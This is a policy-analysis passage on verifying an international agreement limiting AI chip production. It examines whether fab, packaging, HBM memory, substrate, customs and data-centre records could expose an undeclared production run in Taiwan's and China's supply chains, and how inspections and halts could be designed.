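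Governments would worry that if rival states each held a set of keys, either could stop the other's chip production during a dispute. Alkabani and Koushanfar also describe how a designer could disable chips remotely after sale, and few governments would buy processors that a rival could switch off. A treaty should therefore allow only permanent, one-time activation, ban locks that can later disable the chip, and require the treaty body to issue keys within a day unless the request exceeds the declared quantity.

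The lock has to be built into the masks, so chips already in production when an agreement took effect would have no treaty lock. Inspectors would have to count those dies, including the rejects, until new designs replaced them.

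## Whether matching records can rule out an undeclared production run

Suppose a fab makes 1,000 AI wafers, reports 950, and sends those 950 to its usual packager. The records show 59,850 dies leaving the fab and the same number in finished chips, scrap or stock. They match, but no records include the other 50 wafers, which hold about 2,200 good dies, enough for roughly 1,000 processors.

Reconciliation starts from a fab's declaration of a wafer and follows that wafer until it arrives or goes missing. It therefore can't trace an undeclared run, meaning wafers made in a declared fab but left out of its reports. Inspectors further down the chain can discover such a run only if its dies reach a packager or tester they are watching and someone there counts what arrives without relying on the fab's figures.

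Baker lists under-reported output as one of several routes to secret chips, alongside undeclared machines in a known fab and undeclared fabs. To address under-reporting, Baker proposes putting instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply. Some governments may refuse to allow this inside a fab, so it matters how much inspectors could learn from packaging and test alone.

### Where the hidden wafers could go

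If the fab sends its 50 hidden wafers to an honest packager, the packager reports a delivery that has no dispatch note, and software flags it within a day. Reusing the IDs of declared wafers would not help, because the packager would receive the same 50 IDs twice. The fab could describe the wafers as phone chips, but the packager would notice when asked to join the dies to eight stacks of HBM. A fab that knows its packager is honest won't send hidden wafers there, so inspectors should expect to find nothing at honest packagers. Watching them is still useful because it forces the fab to get the wafers packaged elsewhere.

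If a packager colludes with the fab, it leaves the same wafers out of its reports, and the two firms' records match just as those of honest firms would. To detect this, inspectors need a count that neither firm makes, such as one from their own camera and scale at the loading bay. They can also read the chip IDs of packages on the line and look for dies missing from the fab's list. If one package in 200 is undeclared, reading 598 random packages gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one undeclared package (1 − 0.995⁵⁹⁸). This works only if inspectors choose the packages before a manager can clear the line, and it fails if the tester has copied the IDs of declared dies onto undeclared ones.

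Employees at both firms would also know about an undeclared run. Scher and Thiergart include employee interviews in their description of fab inspections. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) recommend paying and protecting whistleblowers in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, but they warn that a government can limit how many people know or stop them from contacting inspectors.

The fab's last option is to use a hidden packaging line. The dies then never enter a plant that inspectors visit, so every declared packager and test house can report truthfully without revealing the run. Inspectors have only indirect evidence, namely the hidden line's purchases and where the finished chips are running.

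### When a second record adds anything

Two records are independent if whoever falsifies one can't also have the other falsified. Separate ownership helps but does not guarantee this. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that each firm would agree to hide wafers. If the fab and the packager decide separately, the chance that both agree is 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). If one ministry can give orders to both, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it decides to cheat, the chance that both records are falsified is 10 per cent, and the packager's record adds no protection.

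Records can also depend on each other without collusion. If a packager's report repeats the number of good dies in the foundry's wafer map, it doesn't independently confirm the foundry's count. A shared customer can also link two companies' records. NVIDIA pays both TSMC and KYEC, and it could ask both to leave out the same order.

In Taiwan's chain, TSMC's fab and packaging records count as one source, and few AI chips go to an outside packager. DIGITIMES forecast that only around 8 per cent of high-end cloud AI accelerators would use "CoWoS-like" packaging from other firms in 2025. The memory makers hold the best outside records. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint figures quoted in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026); the shares add up to 101 because of rounding. Taiwan's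 government could pressure TSMC, KYEC and the Taiwanese substrate makers together, but it has no authority over SK hynix or Samsung in South Korea.

Overflow orders to OSATs are making Taiwan's records somewhat more independent. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's chief executive was still calling CoWoS capacity extremely tight in July 2026, while the company's OSAT partners expanded and Intel offered a competing technology.

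China's domestic chain has more companies, but they are probably less independent. SMIC makes dies for Huawei, and DIGITIMES reports that SJ Semiconductor has Huawei's packaging orders. leonliao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* describes JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian as moving into the same kind of work, along with Chinese suppliers of the machines and materials. How much Ascend packaging each of them does is not public. TrendForce reports that central and local governments are pressing major chipmakers to expand domestic output. The same officials could tell a fab and a packager what to report, although pressure to produce more is not evidence of false reporting.

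Huawei may control even the memory record. TrendForce (2025) relayed a South Korean report that Huawei had brought HBM in-house in response to American export controls. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote, without naming a source, that the company was shipping its own HBM. If Huawei designs the processor, orders the packaging and supplies the memory, there may be no outside invoice to compare with its production figures.

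SMIC also makes enough other chips to hide AI wafers among them. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its capacity for 7-nanometre and better processes at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. They thought making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. The remaining 40,000 can be used for phone processors and other chips, and nobody outside the fab can tell whether a few hundred of them were AI wafers.

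Records are most independent when the chain is divided between rival states. NVIDIA's H200 processors, which the United States now allows into China under licence, are a partial example. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that they must pass through an American testing laboratory on the way from Taiwan to China, which also lets the United States collect a 25 per cent tariff. Neither TSMC nor the Chinese buyer controls the laboratory's count, and the United States has good reason to notice extra chips. But the laboratory counts only the chips it receives, so a split chain can expose a secret run only if the cheating country still needs something that the other side makes.

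### How many packages a given supply of memory allows

In 2026, an undeclared production run would probably be easiest to detect through records of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory made up 63 per cent of the component cost of leading AI chips by late 2025, against 15 per cent for packaging, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, so it leaves the most payments to trace. AI also uses most of the world's HBM supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips took about 90 per cent of HBM and 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced logic wafers (a second Epoch AI analysis gives 12 per cent). A hidden batch of HBM would therefore be harder to pass off as supply for other products than a hidden batch of AI wafers, which could easily be mixed in with wafers for phones.

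If inspectors know the memory supply, they can put a ceiling on production:

most AI packages = (HBM in stock + HBM made + HBM imported − HBM exported) ÷ least HBM in a usable package

Memory supply can set a tight ceiling on NVIDIA's production. Epoch AI expects the company to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If each chip uses eight memory stacks, memory makers deliver 48.2 million stacks for them, and inventories do not change, the ceiling is about 6.02 million packages, or 120,000 more than the expected output. TSMC's CoWoS yield is above 98 per cent (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*). At exactly 98 per cent, failed packages would account for the whole gap. At 99 per cent, only about 60,000 packages would fail, and the other 60,000 could be an undeclared run. Inspectors would have to count the failed packages themselves to tell the difference.

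The HBM stacks would also need an exact count. A 2 per cent error in the number delivered would again cover enough stacks for about 120,000 processors, and public estimates of the HBM market are less precise than that because they start from revenue and assumed prices. Inventory makes counting harder still, as Epoch AI's assumptions about NVIDIA's balance sheet imply that the company held about $1.4 billion of HBM not yet built into chips in January 2026.

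For China the same calculation comes out badly wrong. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, with memory from these sources:

| Processor | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
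| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

An inspector with perfect records from CXMT and XMC would know of 23 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 240,000 processors at 96 gigabytes each. That is less than a sixth of the estimated total. A full inventory of old and smuggled memory would raise the maximum to 750,000 processors, or half the total, and the other half has no HBM.

The 950PR is the biggest problem for this method because it uses the same compute die as the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks its memory resembles LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type found in phones and laptops, and infers from a photograph that the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The slower memory limits the processor's speed at generating text but matters less for reading long prompts, the task Huawei designed it for. An agreement that limits computing power would have to count these processors in full, but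 the HBM makers' records would not show them.

Designers can also raise the ceiling by putting less HBM in each package. Using four stacks per package instead of eight would double the number of packages that a given supply allows, but would reduce performance somewhat. The formula therefore uses the least HBM that a usable package needs, not the amount in the declared product.

A memory maker could also hide output by under-reporting its yield, the share of its chips that work. CXMT plans to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, by the end of 2026, although its yield is only 20 to 30 per cent, according to sources quoted by Popa. SK hynix's yield is about 70 per cent. If CXMT reported 20 per cent while achieving 30, memory declared as enough for 240,000 processors would be enough for 360,000. Inspectors would therefore need to reconcile memory dies as carefully as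 logic dies. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 may be too high for 2026, since Downing wrote in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

### Substrates, machines, borders and data centres

Inspectors could also count interposers and substrates. TSMC's interposer records come from the company under inspection, so they add little. Substrate records are more useful because other firms make the substrates, usually designing each one for a particular package. If a supplier delivered 120,000 substrates for a processor and the packager reported starting 100,000 packages, inspectors could ask to see the other 20,000 substrates. Records from Japanese suppliers would be especially useful for checking Taiwan's chain, and records from any foreign supplier would be especially useful for checking China's. If a hidden Chinese line used Chinese substrates, the supplier records would be held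 by firms under the same government as the packager.

Equipment orders could give earlier warning. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Baker suggests monitoring fab suppliers' sales to look for secret fabs, and the same check would apply to makers of bonding machines and testers. It would work best when few firms are buying, but in 2026 packagers are ordering equipment for large expansions, and any of those orders could include a few extra machines. China also has its own suppliers, including Hwatsing and ACM Research Shanghai. Used machines and officially retired production lines would not appear in sales of new equipment.

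Customs records are strong evidence where parts have to cross a border. When HBM goes from South Korea to Taiwan, two governments record the same shipment, and neither can change the other's entry. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for imports that far exceed what a country's declared facilities need, but they note that a country could evade this check by making the hardware at home or using older chips. Smuggling could also defeat it. Popa's sources say that Chinese firms have sought HBM through unofficial channels since the United States tightened its controls in December 2024, sometimes at several times the normal price.

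Counting chips in use could in principle reveal an undeclared run even if the firms had hidden it well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A secret run of 100,000 chips would be about a tenth of those.

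The total of 20.2 million is also a poor check on secret production, because Epoch AI mostly estimates chip numbers from companies' revenue. Chips a state made in secret for its own use would generate no reported sales, so they would be missing from both the total and the list of owners. To find them, inspectors would have to go into data centres and read chip IDs. A die whose wafer does not appear in the fab's records would be strong evidence of an undeclared run, but inspectors would not find one if the government kept all such chips in an undeclared data centre.

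### The size of a hidden packaging line

By a rough estimate, an undeclared production run would need little equipment. The estimate is for a Blackwell-sized processor with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, and it assumes 44 good dies per wafer and 15 assemblies per interposer wafer. It also assumes that 75 per cent of packages survive, the figure CSIS heard for Huawei's 910C, because a secret line would probably do worse than TSMC. The machine speeds are guesses: 300 dies or stacks placed an hour, and one hour of testing for each package started, with 8,000 working hours a year.

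| Needed in a year | For 10,000 finished chips | For 100,000 finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| Packages started, each with a substrate | 13,300 | 133,000 |
| Compute wafers | 600 | 6,000 |
| Interposer wafers | 890 | 8,900 |
| HBM stacks | 107,000 | 1.07 million |
| Placement machines | 1, busy for 440 hours | 1, busy for 4,400 hours |
| Test positions | 2 | 17 |

The line would also need machines for bumping, moulding, grinding, sawing, inspection and mounting modules on substrates. Because even the smaller line needs at least one of each, it would be more than a tenth the size of the larger one. If the smaller line had 20 machines and the larger one 40, at 30 square metres each including aisles, they would need about 600 and 1,200 square metres of clean floor. These figures are guesses, but even if they are three times too low, the larger line would fit inside an ordinary factory building.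 This assumes that the line gets its interposers from another plant, since making them requires a fab, though not an advanced one.

Such a building would not stand out from above. TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to reach about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese news report. The larger hidden line would process about 740 interposer wafers a month, or 0.6 per cent of that capacity. Outsiders could not detect it by comparing total capacity with total output, because they do not know the capacity that precisely. Epoch AI assumed 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the same date. The difference between 110,000 and 130,000 wafers a month is enough for 3.6 million Blackwell-sized packages a year.

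The supplies would be easier to notice than the building. For 100,000 chips, the operator would need more than a million HBM stacks, about half of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. If the hidden processors used ordinary memory like the 950PR's, the operator would not need HBM, and the packaging would be easier too.

Wafers are harder to do without. A fab shipping 20,000 wafers a month would have to hide 2.5 per cent of its output to supply the larger line, or 0.25 per cent for the smaller one. Poor yields raise these figures. At the 16 fully functional dies per wafer that CSIS reported for SMIC, 100,000 processors would take about 16,700 wafers, or 2.3 per cent of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for the year. However, a stock of dies from before the agreement, such as Huawei built up from TSMC, could supply the line for a while without any undeclared run.

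Chips are easier to find once they are running. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a data centre equivalent to 10,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 processors draws about 10 megawatts, and that satellites can reliably spot facilities above that size by their cooling equipment. A year's output from the larger line would draw at least 100 megawatts in one place. The owner could divide the chips among a hundred one-megawatt buildings, where the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. It would then be harder to use all the chips for one training run.

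### Concentration and the threat to halt production

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic because they think the industry is concentrated enough to make both tracking and a halt feasible. They also judge that nobody can build a secret fab for frontier chips today. If that is right, every undeclared run has to start in a fab that inspectors already know about, and halting that fab would stop a hidden packaging line once its stocks ran out.

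The figures for 2026 support much of this. Three companies earn almost all HBM revenue, and most of the planned growth in advanced packaging is at TSMC. AsiaAI.FYI reports a target of 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month by 2028, and Chen cites market talk of at least 200,000 in 2027. This growth would mean more wafers to track but not many more companies.

Packaging is spreading in China, however. Between May and July 2026, Chinese companies announced nearly ten major advanced packaging projects worth almost 40 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026). Several are for car chips or ordinary memory. Others are for AI, including a 7.8 billion yuan JCET plant in Shanghai that is meant for AI servers and high-end graphics processors and should start production in the second half of 2028. Export controls have slowed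 this work less than they have slowed Chinese fabs. Asia Times describes China's packaging and test industry as sophisticated and relatively immune to American technology blocks.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years. That expectation seems safe for leading-edge fabs and reasonable for HBM outside China, but optimistic for packaging after 2028. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to ease the longer governments delay.

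Concentration also helps verification less than they suggest. It reduces the number of sites that inspectors have to visit, but it can make the records less independent, as it does when TSMC both makes and packages a die. Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not modelled how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those checks are the hard part of detecting undeclared runs, because the government responsible for tracking the chips may be the one hiding them.

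A halt is a credible response when a fab openly refuses to be tracked, but it is much harder to use against a fab whose records all match. If inspectors needed proof of a hidden run before ordering a halt, a careful cheater would never give them any. If they could halt any fab where they were unable to rule out a hidden run, SMIC would have to stop at once, and packagers' records could never justify a restart because they cannot rule out a hidden run. China would be unlikely to sign such an agreement. The parties would have to tie the halt to something inspectors can observe, such as a refused visit, a die from an unlisted wafer or a delivery of HBM that nobody can account for.
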